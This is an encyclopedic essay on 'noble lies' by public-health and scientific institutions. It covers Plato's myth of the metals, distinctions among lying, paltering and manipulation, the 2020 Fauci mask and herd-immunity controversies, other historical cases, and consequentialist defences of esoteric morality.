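# Noble lies by scientific institutions: ethics, public trust and honest warnings about AI

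## What is a noble lie?

A noble lie is a statement that an authority believes to be false but makes anyway because it thinks doing so will benefit the public. The phrase goes back to Plato, and since the COVID-19 pandemic critics have used it against health officials and scientists whom they suspect of bending the truth to influence behaviour. The charge often conflates whether a statement was a lie, whether it was morally wrong, and whether it reduced trust. The answers can differ, because an official can say something false in good faith, and a lie can go undetected for years without reducing anyone's trust.

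### Plato's myth of the metals

The phrase "noble lie" comes from Book III of Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC in which Socrates and his friends design an ideal city. In Paul Shorey's translation, *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), Socrates wants a story that will unite the citizens, and he is embarrassed to tell it. The citizens are to believe that their upbringing was a kind of dream, and that during that time the earth, their mother, was really forming them underground, along with their weapons and equipment. They should therefore defend the land as they would a parent and treat one another as siblings.

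The story then turns from kinship to rank. God mixed gold into the people fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who help them, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Children mostly take after their parents, but a golden parent can have a silver child, and a farmer can have a golden one. The rulers must watch for this, sending their own iron or brass children down to join the workers, without pity, and raising up any golden or silver child born to the workers. To justify this, they will cite an oracle that the city will fall when a man of iron or brass guards it. Socrates hopes that the tale will leave people "more inclined to care for the state and one another".

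Socrates wants the rulers themselves to believe the story, if possible, then the soldiers, then everyone else. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would accept it but thinks their descendants might, in which case nobody in the city would eventually know that it was false. In modern discussions of noble lies, by contrast, insiders know the truth and the public does not.

An earlier passage of the *Republic* is closer to the modern idea. Plato has Socrates argue that falsehood is useful to human beings as a kind of medicine, which only doctors should handle. Rulers may therefore lie to enemies or citizens for the benefit of the state, but nobody else may lie. A private citizen who lies to the rulers does something worse than a patient who misleads his doctor. The comparison depends on rulers knowing what is good for a city as reliably as doctors know what is good for a body,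 and much of the later debate is about whether they do.

The English translation may also make the idea sound more scandalous than the Greek, *gennaion pseudos*. Catherine Rowett, in *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie*, points out that *pseudos* means "false", and that "lie" is perhaps too strong, since not all falsehoods are lies. Some therefore translate the phrase as "noble falsehood". She also rejects the common view that Plato wanted to trick people into accepting unequal roles. On her reading, the sorting by metals comes at about 18 or 20, at the end of a schooling that all children share, so that talent rather than birth decides a person's place. The rulers, once educated, recognise the tale as a metaphor for something true. If she is right, Plato's rulers are not lying in the modern sense, because they believe what the story means. Present-day usage is far from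 either reading. Brown and de Barra (2023) note in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* that people now commonly use the term for any lie to the public that serves the stability of the state.

### Lying and its neighbours

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the most widely accepted one, which has four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is somewhere else, but the guards find him there and arrest him.

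In a hypothetical case, a fever is spreading through a city, and the health agency has a tablet that helps prevent it. The tablet reduces the number of people who fall severely ill from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but it also tears a tendon in 1 in 1,000 people who take it. The agency's director knows these figures and wants people to take the tablet.

An official who knows that a drug has torn patients' tendons lies if she announces that it has no serious side effects. If early trials found no injuries and she believed the same announcement when she made it, she made an honest mistake. She may still lose some of the public's confidence, even if she corrects herself when reports of torn tendons arrive. If she repeats the claim after reading those reports, she lies. Her words are the same in each case, so judging whether she lied requires evidence of what she believed at the time, beyond a recording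 of the press conference.

She could also mislead people without saying anything false. If a reporter asks whether the tablet damages tendons, she could reply that most people who take it feel perfectly well. This is true, but she says it so that listeners will conclude that the answer is no. Philosophers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Or she could print a leaflet that does not mention tendons. The standard definition of a lie requires a statement, so an omission cannot be one. It can still be deception, which Brown and de Barra take to include deliberately keeping someone from a true belief they would otherwise have reached.

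Selective emphasis is harder to identify because the text may include every relevant fact. The director puts "halves your risk of severe illness" in the headline and "tendon injury: 1 in 1,000" at the bottom. Both statements are accurate, but the first describes a fall from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A reader who saw the benefit and the harm in the same units might well decide differently.

Finally, she could leave out the figures and put up posters of a child at a graveside. This might be manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Manipulation doesn't have to leave anyone with a false belief. Philosophers disagree about where it starts, and many advertisers appeal to emotion openly.

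Some philosophers would call the reply about feeling well a lie too, since she meant it to deceive. The narrower use of "lie" is more helpful when someone accuses an institution, because a liar has to deny knowing the statement was false, while a palterer can point out that every word was true.

### Everyday non-honesty in health advice

Official health advice probably misleads people mainly by means other than outright lies. Brown and de Barra describe twelve common practices that risk falling short of honesty, most of them with examples from well-known health bodies and websites.

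| Practice | What the communicator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude neglect | Recommends something without giving the size of the benefit | Britain's National Health Service (NHS) urges women to attend cervical screening, with no figure for how likely it is to help them |
| Harm neglect | Leaves out harms or plays them down | Advice on screening that does not quantify the risk of unnecessary treatment |
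| Denominator neglect | Gives a count with nothing to compare it with | Breast screening "saves around 1300 lives each year in the UK" |
| Outcome swamping | Lists many outcomes and no likelihoods | A Mayo Clinic page on obesity that runs from heart disease to shame and guilt |
| Relative over absolute risk | Reports a proportional change alone | "25%" fewer breast cancer deaths with mammography, which is 1 fewer per 1,000 women |
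| Mismatched reporting | Gives benefits as relative risks and harms as absolute ones | A bowel examination that cuts the risk of death by 59% and perforates the bowel in 1 case in 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Upper bounds | Quotes the most favourable figure | Exercise lowers the risk of early death by "up to 30%" |
| Spurious precision | Picks one exact number where others are as justifiable | Five portions of fruit and vegetables a day in Britain, seven to ten in Canada, from the same report |
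| Uncertainty laundering | Drops the doubts | Exercise as a "miracle cure", though in depression trials about one person in four gained meaningfully |
| Causation laundering | Presents a correlation as a cause | "Breastfeeding improves IQ", from the World Health Organization (WHO), though some of the stronger studies find no effect |
| Eliding absence of evidence with evidence of absence | Lets "no evidence yet" pass for "no" | The WHO's statement of April 2020 that there was "no evidence" of immunity after COVID-19 |
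| Bogus legitimisation | Borrows authority that proves little | The website Healthline's "Trusted Source" label for any paper in a large public archive |

Brown and de Barra claim only that these practices risk being non-honest, and they are right to be cautious. Someone who misleads by accident does not deceive, and the intentions of a large organisation are hard to establish. A press officer may just be copying the source, since articles in the *BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA* also used mismatched reporting about a third of the time when they described the benefits and harms of treatments. But most of the practices push the reader towards the recommended behaviour, and that effect is easy to foresee. Brown and de Barra think that when the communicator has an obvious motive, a gap between evidence and claim suggests intent but does not prove it. They are firmer where an official has admitted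 to shaping a message for effect, as with American statements about masks in 2020, which they say "look like noble lies".

In a later paper, *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (2024), Rebecca Brown moves the question from intentions to expectations and distinguishes informing from persuading. Informing means giving a balanced picture of the evidence as one sees it, and choosing what to include by what the audience would find relevant. Persuading means selecting reasons to produce a particular belief or action. Persuasion is "sneaky" when it looks like information, with a neutral tone, scientific language and a few numbers. The director's leaflet is sneaky in this sense, but a campaign that shames drink-drivers is not, since nobody mistakes it for a balanced review.

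Brown's argument relies on listeners assuming that a speaker has told them what is relevant. When a doctor praises a treatment at length and barely mentions its drawbacks, the patient reasonably infers that it has none worth knowing. One could reply that the public already discounts health campaigns as it would a used-car salesman's pitch. Brown accepts that this would make the practice less wrong, and that researchers would have to find out what audiences expect. But where expectations are mixed, she thinks the communicator should err towards candour, because misleading someone who expects honesty is worse than being frank with someone who expects a sales pitch.

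### For whose good?

Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism as one party interfering with another's liberty or autonomy, without consent, only because it believes the other will be better off. Lying is one of his clear cases of interference, so a paternalistic lie is one that the speaker tells for the listener's own good. Andreas Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* gives the example of a husband who fears that his wife may attempt suicide and tells her that there are no sleeping pills in the house. Stokke contrasts this with the philosophers' stock case of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where the intended victim is, where a lie would be meant to help the victim rather than the listener. Both lies are prosocial, meaning that they aim to benefit someone other than the liar.

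If the director hides the tendon injuries so that people will protect themselves, her lie is paternalistic. If tablets run short and she announces that they do nothing for healthy people, so that nurses can have them, she is lying for the sake of third parties and putting her listeners at higher risk of illness.

The two lies need different defences. To justify hiding the injuries, she has to claim that she knows better than her listeners what is good for them, but a professional violinist might sensibly prefer the risk of fever to the risk of a torn tendon. The shortage lie doesn't require that claim. She has to show that the nurses' need outweighs what the listeners lose, and that rationing or an open appeal would have failed.

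Stokke sets out one reason for thinking that paternalistic lies are harder to defend. If people have a claim to govern their own lives, a paternalistic lie violates that claim as well as the ordinary duty not to lie. The murderer has no such claim, because his plan to kill someone else is not a decision about his own life. Other philosophers see no special problem with paternalistic lies and weigh only the harm averted. On their view, the lie about the sleeping pills may be as defensible as the lie to the murderer. Brown leans towards the stricter view. If sneaky persuasion is ever justified, she expects it to be where third parties face large harms, and she thinks it unlikely where only the recipient's own health is at stake. Still, comparing the shortage lie with the lie to the murderer makes it look more defensible than it is, because people who want a tablet are making a decision about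 their own lives and have threatened nobody.

Public announcements make it even harder to tell whether a lie is for the hearers' own good, because everyone hears them. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when an authority interferes with a larger group than it protects. The director's silence about tendons may be good for the elderly, who are most likely to fall severely ill, but bad for young athletes, who would do better without the tablet and so are not being deceived for their own good.

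*Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* gives the common definition of a related idea, epistemic paternalism, as interfering with a person's inquiry without their consent in order to improve their own grasp of the truth. The standard example, from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury because jurors would give it too much weight. In discussions of public health, the term often also covers interference meant to improve people's choices. Epistemic paternalism need not involve a lie. Brown and de Barra offer a borderline case: people who drink a little have better health on average than people who never drink, probably because many abstainers were already ill or had given up after a drinking problem. An official who fears that the public will draw the wrong conclusion may be tempted to say simply that any drinking carries risk. The official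 would be distorting the evidence to give people a more accurate belief about alcohol. An ordinary summary is different because readers can still find what it leaves out.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that people hold towards an institution, and trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves it. A lie damages trustworthiness immediately, even if nobody notices, but usually damages trust only when the public finds out. Brown makes the same distinction, describing sneaky persuasion as behaviour that is already untrustworthy and would probably lead to a loss of trust if it came to light. A scrupulously honest agency can also be unpopular and widely disbelieved. Opinion polls measure trust, so neither a high score nor a falling one is evidence of whether officials have been honest.

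People also trust others for different reasons. Integrity-based trust means relying on someone because one expects what they say to be true, and benevolence-based trust means relying on someone because one expects them to mean well. A patient can be certain that her doctor cares about her but still doubt his optimistic forecasts, and a taxpayer can accept an auditor's figures without thinking the auditor is on his side. If the lie about tendons came out, a citizen might still think well of the director for trying to protect people, but no longer take her word about the next medicine. If the shortage lie came out, she could lose both kinds of trust, at least among people who went without a tablet on her advice and then caught the fever.

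## Which institutions have been accused of it, and is the charge fair?

The shortage lie in the tablet example resembles the best-known real accusation of this kind. Critics say American health officials told the public in early 2020 that masks were useless because they wanted to save the masks for hospitals. Most of the argument is about Anthony Fauci, who then directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and was the government's most prominent scientist during the pandemic. Some of his emails and much of his diary have since become public, so there is unusually good evidence of what he believed when he gave the advice.

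### Masks, 2020

According to a review by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Fauci told CNN on 2 February 2020 that a mask might be better than nothing but was not complete protection. Three days later Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, asked him by email whether she should take a mask to the airport. He advised against it, in a reply that Kertscher (2021) quotes in *A social media post using old Fauci email*. Fauci wrote that masks were really for infected people, to stop them infecting others, and that the virus was small enough to pass through the kind sold in drugstores. He added that such a mask might give "some slight benefit" against droplets if someone coughed on her, but that she was going somewhere with very little risk.

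He soon became more emphatic in public. *USA Today* reported on 19 February that he saw "absolutely no reason whatsoever" for Americans to wear a mask. On 29 February the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, tweeted that people should stop buying masks. Adams wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in keeping the general public from catching the virus, but that a shortage among health workers would put everyone at risk.

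Then, on 8 March, Fauci told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that "there's no reason to be walking around with a mask". Critics usually quote only that line, but the longer extract in *Marco Rubio says Anthony Fauci lied about masks. Fauci didn't* (Greenberg, 2020) is less categorical. Fauci said that a mask might block a droplet, that wearers keep touching their faces, and that he had nothing against anyone who wanted to wear one. When the interviewer said this could cause a shortage of masks, he answered, "Exactly, that's the point."

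On 27 March he told a San Francisco television station that "when we say you don't need to wear a mask", the real message was to give masks first to the people who needed them. If there were plenty, he added, everyone could get "some degree of protection". On 3 April, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings in public, and Fauci endorsed the change.

That June he spoke about supply again, telling the financial site TheStreet, in remarks reported by The Hill, that the public health community had been worried because surgical masks and N95s, the close-fitting kind that filter fine particles, were very scarce. In NPR's *Fauci* (2020), the interviewer asked him on 1 July why officials had said that masks didn't work instead of saying that there weren't enough. He replied that they had failed to get across that masks were imperfect, and that they had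 since realised how many people without symptoms could spread the virus. But he conceded that the mixed message had done harm, though he said it was "well meant" as a way to keep masks for health workers.

### Did he lie about masks?

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, picked up the charge of noble lying early on from a *New York Times* op-ed by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. The best-known version is a July 2021 *Slate* essay by Kerrington Powell and the oncologist Vinay Prasad, which The Trumpet's *The noble lies of COVID-19* quotes at length. They argue that the evidence on masks was much the same in early March as in April, so either Fauci was dishonest in March, to prevent a run on masks, or he meant what he said then and promoted cloth masks later for some other reason, such as drawing attention away from surgical masks or giving frightened people a sense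 of control. Either way, they conclude, one of his two positions did not reflect the evidence as he saw it.

This leaves out the possibility that he changed his mind about the same evidence. Ari Schulman argues in an essay excerpted by National Review that the experts did roughly this. He thinks their judgement of how to act on weak evidence shifted, while most reporting suggested that the science itself had changed. The growing outbreak could explain the shift. In February few Americans were likely to meet an infected person, so a slightly useful mask was hardly worth the trouble. By the end of March the country had more than 4,300 deaths, and the same slight benefit looked valuable.

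Powell and Prasad define a noble lie more broadly than most philosophers would. Their definition, quoted in Geekery Today's *Tactical Communication* (2021), covers information that experts consider "possibly or definitively false". An official who repeats a doubtful claim too confidently is therefore telling a noble lie by their definition, but is only overstating the case on the stricter view that liars must disbelieve what they say.

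Peter Sandman, a consultant who has advised companies, governments and activists on risk communication for more than forty years, makes the charge more bluntly in *Public Health Tells Noble Lies* (2022). He writes that Fauci discouraged masks to save them for health workers, "not because he thought it was true", and "later acknowledged the lie". The second claim overstates what Fauci said, because he admitted to the motive but not to disbelieving his own advice. He could have wanted nurses to have the masks and also thought they would do little for anyone else.

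The best evidence Fauci's defenders have is his email to Burwell. One mask for a former colleague would not have affected hospital supplies, and he gave her much the same advice as he gave the public, without mentioning a shortage. Kertscher and Greenberg both cite the expert consensus of the time and rate the accusation of lying false. A review in the Claremont Review of Books likewise describes doubt about public masking as conventional wisdom before the pandemic. The email is strong evidence that Fauci was sincere in early February, but weaker evidence that he was sincere on 8 March, a month later. It is weaker still for 27 March, when he told an interviewer that saying "you don't need" a mask was really a message about priorities.

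The fact-checkers also say that researchers did not yet know that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. Reason's *Anthony Fauci May Not Have 'Lied' About Face Masks* disputes this, citing four reports from January and February 2020. One estimated that 31% of infected people had no symptoms, and another described a carrier from Wuhan who had apparently infected four others without feeling ill. The earliest, a letter about cases in Germany, is weak evidence because the traveller at its centre turned out to have had mild symptoms. The other three still showed, well before April, that people without symptoms might be spreading the virus. Fauci told *The Washington Post* that officials had not realised the "extent" of such spread, which is easier to defend than the claim that nobody knew about it.

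Reason also points out that it was odd to say masks protected nurses but not the public. In a 2013 experiment, surgical masks fitted to a dummy head cut its exposure to live influenza virus about sixfold on average. The distinction is partly defensible, because a nurse spends whole shifts beside infected patients, so even an imperfect mask helps her much more than it helps a shopper in a town with few cases. That would justify telling shoppers that they probably did not need a mask yet, but not Adams's claim that masks were "NOT effective" for the public.

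The magazine concludes that Fauci was sincere both when he doubted masks and when he recommended them, but misleading about why he had changed his mind. This fits the record better than his accusers' view or the fact-checkers'. There is no good evidence that he believed his statement on *60 Minutes* to be false. But by late March, on his own account, officials were saying that the public did not need masks when they meant that health workers should get them first, and most listeners had no way of knowing that. If any officials did believe that masks would help the public, they were lying to protect health workers, at some risk to the people they were addressing, so the lie was not paternalistic.

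### What the 2026 diary adds

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has for years accused Fauci of lying. In July 2026 he released more than 1,100 pages of Fauci's diary entries from December 2019 to December 2022, as Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary.'* (2026) reported. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Fox News that his agency had extracted them from government computers, according to Fortune (2026). Fauci appeared before Paul's committee on 29 July and declined to answer questions, invoking his constitutional right against self-incrimination more than 100 times, but his refusal is not evidence about masks either way.

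A Facebook graphic soon claimed that Fauci had written in his diary on 28 February 2020 that masks were "not really effective in preventing infection of the public", and contrasted this with his endorsement of masks in April. Tuquero (2026), in *Did Fauci's private diary entries contradict his public stances*, traced the quotation to a paraphrase of the email to Burwell, which had been public since 2021. Even if the quotation had come from the diary, it would have helped to clear Fauci of lying in March, because it would have shown that he privately believed what he was telling the public.

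On 31 March 2020, three days before the CDC changed its advice, Fauci wrote in his diary that "we probably were too strong in saying masks do not work". This reads like an admission of overstatement rather than deceit, since someone who had knowingly deceived the public might have put it more harshly. The entry doesn't show when he came to that view, so it can't settle what he believed on 8 March.

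It does strengthen Reason's complaint. When Fauci recommended masks on 3 April, he explained that the data showed they protect others better than they protect the wearer. He could have added that officials had put the earlier advice too strongly, since he had just written as much in private. He came closer to saying so over the following years. In an interview that Poynter (2022) quotes, he agreed that he would take back what he had said about masks and would have "analyzed it a little bit better". In 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fauci unmasked*, he told Republicans in Congress that he had relied on exaggerated information about how severe the mask shortage was.

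Otherwise the diary adds little on this subject. Sen. Rand Paul mainly accuses Fauci of privately taking a laboratory origin for the virus more seriously than he let on, and the diary summary on Paul's office's *Featured Files* (2026) doesn't mention masks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the diary mostly matches Fauci's 2024 memoir and his earlier testimony. It quotes Mitch Benzine, who led the questioning of Fauci for House Republicans, as unsure what the entries add to the debate. Gounder, who advised Joe Biden on COVID-19 and is not a neutral observer, reports in *What Fauci's diary says about COVID's origins, schools, and boosters* that the release lacks the volume covering December 2021 to May 2022, but that period is well after the disputed statements on masks.

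### Herd immunity, December 2020

The other famous accusation against Fauci concerns the herd immunity threshold, the share of people who must be immune for an outbreak to shrink by itself. In the simplest model, this share is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The threshold is about 67% if *R* is 3, and 75% if *R* is 4. The share of people vaccinated must be a little higher, because no vaccine works for everyone. If *R* is 4 and the vaccine blocks 95% of infections, 75% divided by 0.95, or about 79%, must be vaccinated.

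Nobody knew *R* exactly in 2020, and the model assumes that people mix at random, which they don't, so honest experts could give quite different figures. But Fauci's own figure kept rising. Early in the pandemic he gave the common estimate of 60 to 70%. In about November he said 70 to 75%, and in mid-December he told CNBC "75, 80, 85 percent".

In an interview published on 24 December 2020, Anthony Fauci told *The New York Times* why he had raised his estimate of the share of people who needed to be vaccinated for herd immunity. The Washington Times (2020) reported that he had moved the figure partly because of new science and partly because he felt the public was ready to hear it. When polls found that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, he was saying 70 to 75%. When newer surveys put the share at 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit", and went to 80 or 85%.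 He said he believed the real range was somewhere between 70 and 90%, but "I'm not going to say 90 percent". He worried that so high a figure would discourage people from getting vaccinated. A target far above the share of people willing to take a vaccine might have made the effort look hopeless.

Three days later CNN (2020) asked him why he hadn't been straight with the public. He replied that the figures were "pure estimates", and that he had based the 85% on a comparison with measles. Measles outbreaks begin when vaccination falls below about 90%, and he supposed that a slightly lower rate would be enough for the new virus because it was less contagious. Dana Bash, the interviewer, pointed out that this did not explain the polls, and asked whether he had based the number on what people could accept. "It's a bit of that," he said. He gave the range on CNN as 70 to 85%, although he had just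 told the *Times* that it might reach 90%.

This is a stronger case than the one about masks, mainly because Fauci volunteered both the range he believed in and his reason for not giving all of it, so nobody has to guess what he was thinking. He was also giving an estimate, and people expect a scientist's percentage to depend only on the science, whereas they know that advice about masks may also reflect supply, cost and convenience. Powell and Prasad call the estimate Fauci's second noble lie. A New Republic columnist who professed deep admiration for Fauci made a similar judgement, concluding that he had been saying "what he thought the American people could take".

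This is still not quite a textbook lie, because 70 to 75% fell within the range Fauci thought possible and he may not have believed it to be false. But suppose a plumber expects a repair to cost between £700 and £900, and tells the customer "£700 to £750" because she looks likely to refuse anything more. The plumber has deceived her, even if the bill comes to £740. Fauci seems to have done something similar, though new evidence accounts for part of the change in his estimate, and he never said exactly what his private range had been in November. The charge that he shaded the number to influence behaviour is therefore fair, and he largely admitted it.

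The practical harm was probably small, since few people can have decided whether to get vaccinated by comparing 75% with 85%. But Fauci could have answered honestly, as he did a year later when CBS News asked about the same threshold. He said that nobody knew the number and that it kept changing because immunity wanes.

### Half-truths and a buried study

Sandman thinks the dishonesty about masks was normal, and that the episode was unusual because officials had to reverse themselves within weeks. He says health officials first decide what people should do, then choose the facts that support it, while trying not to lie outright. One of his pandemic examples is American officials' refusal to count a past infection towards a person's vaccination requirement, even though he thought the evidence suggested that infection protected at least as well as one dose. He also cites reporting that the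 CDC held back data on how well vaccines and boosters worked, partly because it feared people would misinterpret the data.

Powell and Prasad also cite a CDC tweet from June 2021, which used a report on rising hospital admissions among adolescents to urge vaccination. The report was accurate for the period it covered, but admissions had fallen again by the time of the tweet. The staff who wrote it were paltering if they knew this, and careless if they were simply promoting the agency's latest report. Most of these accusations are weak for the same reason. The gap between the message and the evidence is clear, but Sandman, Powell and Prasad have to infer the motive.

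Sandman's best example of a damaging truth is about measles. Between 2010 and 2020 the United States averaged fewer than 300 measles cases a year. About one child in 20 with measles develops pneumonia, which makes roughly 15 pneumonia cases a year. American children also received nearly 10 million doses of the measles vaccine a year, and about one dose in 200,000 causes a severe allergic reaction, which makes about 50 reactions. Sandman argues that the vaccine was therefore the greater of two tiny risks for a single child surrounded by vaccinated children. His calculation holds only while nearly everyone else vaccinates; before the vaccine, measles killed 400 to 500 American children a year. Sandman says hardly any doctor would explain this to a hesitant parent, and one told him that doing so would be malpractice. A doctor who doesn't mention it isn't lying, but she would be if she had done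 the calculation and still told the parent that the vaccine was safer for that particular child.

Sandman also describes a case that looks like a straightforward lie. In 1981 he began volunteering for a state chapter of the American Cancer Society, which sold companies programmes to help their employees stop smoking. The chapter commissioned a study to show how much smokers cost their employers. The study found that smokers saved their employers money, because they died sooner after retirement and so cost less in pensions and health care. The chapter suppressed the study and kept telling companies that the programmes would save them money. Sandman argued for dropping the claim but was overruled on the grounds that health was a higher value than truth.

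If he remembers correctly, the staff had read the evidence and did not dispute it, but said the opposite to get a sale. The lie was prosocial but not paternalistic, because it deceived employers for the sake of their employees. The only evidence is his memory, but insiders may often be the only people able to report such a lie. An outsider would have seen a health charity making a plausible claim about the costs of smoking.

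Sandman had trouble publishing the column in which he tells this story. *The New York Times* invited him to write it in December 2021 and then turned it down, as did several other outlets. Some editors told him they feared vaccine opponents would exploit it. One admitted that she too was putting health ahead of truth.

### Philadelphia, 1918

The motive was different in Philadelphia during the 1918 influenza pandemic. The city had planned a parade for 28 September to sell Liberty Loans, the bonds that financed America's part in the First World War. Influenza had already spread among sailors at the navy yard, and doctors urged Wilmer Krusen, the public health director, to cancel. He played down the danger and let the parade go ahead. About 200,000 people attended. Within days hospitals were full, and more than 12,000 Philadelphians died that autumn, although many would have caught the disease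 without a parade.

In *The Great Influenza* (2004), the historian John Barry treats the episode as a lesson in what happens when officials lie to keep up morale. Krusen's critics can show that he had heard the warnings, but it is harder to show that he believed them. Doctors disagreed about how dangerous the outbreak was, and an official under pressure to support the war had strong reason to believe the hopeful ones, so he may have deceived himself before he misled anyone else.

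The reassurances that followed are harder to excuse. Barry recounts that when daily deaths in the city passed 200, the authorities announced that the epidemic had peaked, and that they said much the same at 300. Daily deaths eventually reached 759. A wrong forecast can be sincere, but officials who keep announcing the peak while deaths climb are no longer reporting what the evidence suggests. People could see the coffins, so it didn't take a leaked email to expose the officials. The reassurances weren't mainly paternalistic either, since they served the war effort and the people who believed them bore the risk.

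### Cancer diagnoses

Doctors who hid cancer diagnoses from their patients did so knowingly. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published *What to Tell Cancer Patients*, a survey of 219 doctors at a Chicago hospital. About 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Their reasons were paternalistic. They feared that the news would destroy hope or lead to suicide, and many assumed that patients did not want to know.

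Eighteen years later Dennis Novack and colleagues (1979), in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, put the same questions to 264 doctors at a hospital in Rochester, New York, and 97% preferred to tell patients their diagnosis. The surveys covered different hospitals and asked about preferences, so they cannot show exactly how practice changed. Treatment had also improved, so the diagnosis was less likely to mean death. Still, such a large reversal within a generation suggests that the old rule was never based on firm knowledge of what patients could bear.

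Whether a doctor lied depended on what he told the patient. A doctor who told a man with stomach cancer that he had an ulcer was lying. One who spoke of "a growth" was paltering, and one who changed the subject was withholding. Oken's figure of 90% combines all three. Many patients must have worked out the truth from their treatment or their relatives' faces. But doctors discussed the policy openly in their profession's leading journal.

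### Cigarettes and other nicotine products

Health bodies still face a version of this choice when they talk about nicotine. Burning tobacco causes most of the harm from smoking, so a smoker who switches completely to a product that doesn't burn will usually be much better off. The Royal College of Physicians in London concluded in *Nicotine without Smoke* (2016) that the long-term harm from e-cigarettes was unlikely to exceed 5% of the harm from smoking. Yet many American adults believe that vaping is at least as dangerous as smoking.

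Official wording probably contributes to the mistake. A 1986 American law required makers of smokeless tobacco to print warnings, including one that the product "is not a safe alternative to cigarettes". This is true, since smokeless tobacco can cause cancer. But a reader may easily take "not safe" to mean "not safer", as the tobacco researcher Lynn Kozlowski has long complained. If the people who choose such wording intend readers to make this mistake, they are paltering.

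They may have better reasons than that. Tobacco companies once sold "light" cigarettes to worried smokers as a healthier choice, which they were not, so health officials have grounds to distrust any claim of reduced harm. Nobody has yet followed people who vape for forty years, and an official who thinks the 5% figure is a guess can leave it out in good faith. "Lie" is therefore the wrong word for most of these messages, and there has been nothing to expose, because the comparison has been in published reports all along.

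The main motive is to protect teenagers, who might take up nicotine if they heard that some forms were fairly safe. But the warning also reaches a 50-year-old who has smoked since school. If she reads that no tobacco product is safe, she may reasonably decide there is no point in switching.

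## Can lying to the public for its own good be justified?

Most of the people accused in these cases could say in their defence that they expected the public to be healthier for not hearing the whole truth. Philosophers disagree about whether that could ever justify lying. Some think a lie is right whenever it does more good than honesty would, and a few think lying is always wrong. Many think a government may lie in rare emergencies, but disagree about which emergencies qualify.

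### The argument from consequences

The simplest defence of noble lies comes from consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. If that view is true, and a lie to the public sometimes has better results than anything honest an official could say or do, then officials sometimes ought to lie. The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny either that only results matter or that a lie to the public ever has better results than every honest alternative.

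Consequentialists also have doubts about how often such lies are justified. John Stuart Mill, as Stokke reports, thought that lying makes the liar less honest in general and undermines trust in others. R. M. Hare thought people too easily persuade themselves that a convenient lie does a lot of good and little harm. But these claims are about what usually happens, so they don't rule out a justified lie in unusual cases, such as when nobody ever discovers it.

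Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that it may be right to do in near secrecy "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world". In the passages that Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints, he starts from the fact that societies depend on simple rules, such as telling the truth and keeping promises. A careful utilitarian will notice cases where breaking a rule would do good, but if he breaks it openly, other people may copy him in cases where it does harm. Whether an act has good results can therefore depend on who finds out about it.

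He admitted that this was paradoxical and, although he published the idea, he saw that it applied to itself. People who believe that secrecy can make an act right will use that belief to excuse bad acts, so a utilitarian should keep the idea fairly secret too. Philosophers call this view esoteric morality.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick with a series of examples. In one, a soldier who faces life in prison for desertion begs for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two trusted people know what he did. The general gives him a job behind the lines, orders them to keep quiet and has the records destroyed. The army would fight less well if it learned that fathers could desert without punishment, but nobody else finds out, so the children keep their father and the army loses nothing. The general may have done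 right, although doing the same thing openly would have been wrong.

Another example, much harder to accept, is a surgeon who could kill a patient during a risky brain operation without anyone suspecting, and use the patient's organs to save four other people. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that this would be right if the surgeon could be certain of secrecy and would never be tempted to try it in a riskier case. They add that no real surgeon has that certainty, and that it is probably best to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it.

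Many readers will take the surgeon example as a reason to reject consequentialism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that people ought to recoil from esoteric morality, because society would be worse if they didn't, and that this reaction doesn't make esoteric morality false. They may be right, but the same reply would defend consequentialism against almost any example, however horrible, and it gives no reason to believe the theory.

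Their charity example is closer to public health. Suppose comfortable people ought to give the poor everything they can spare. If philosophers say so, most people will ignore them. If they ask for 10% of income, many people will give it, and the poor will get more. So consequentialists should ask for 10% in public, and tell the rare person who would give more to do so. This resembles Fauci's handling of the herd immunity threshold, because both involve choosing a number partly for what the audience will accept.

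But a request for 10% doesn't have to involve a lie. In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets* (2023), Singer told the podcaster Joseph Walker that if anyone pressed him, he would say that 10% was a guideline for general use and that giving more would do more good. A herd immunity threshold is different because it is an estimate of a fact, and people who hear it assume the speaker believes it.

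Walker also asked Singer for a noble lie that had worked. All the ones Walker could think of, including the advice about masks, had backfired, though he pointed out that the successful ones might still be hidden. Singer said there surely were some but couldn't name one offhand. He thought instead of the invasion of Iraq, which he thinks some of George W. Bush's circle supported while knowing that Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction. Singer's unprepared answer is weak evidence that noble lies fail. But if the successes are hidden, defenders of noble lies can't cite them, and have to rely on invented cases about generals and surgeons to argue that some lies do more good than honesty.

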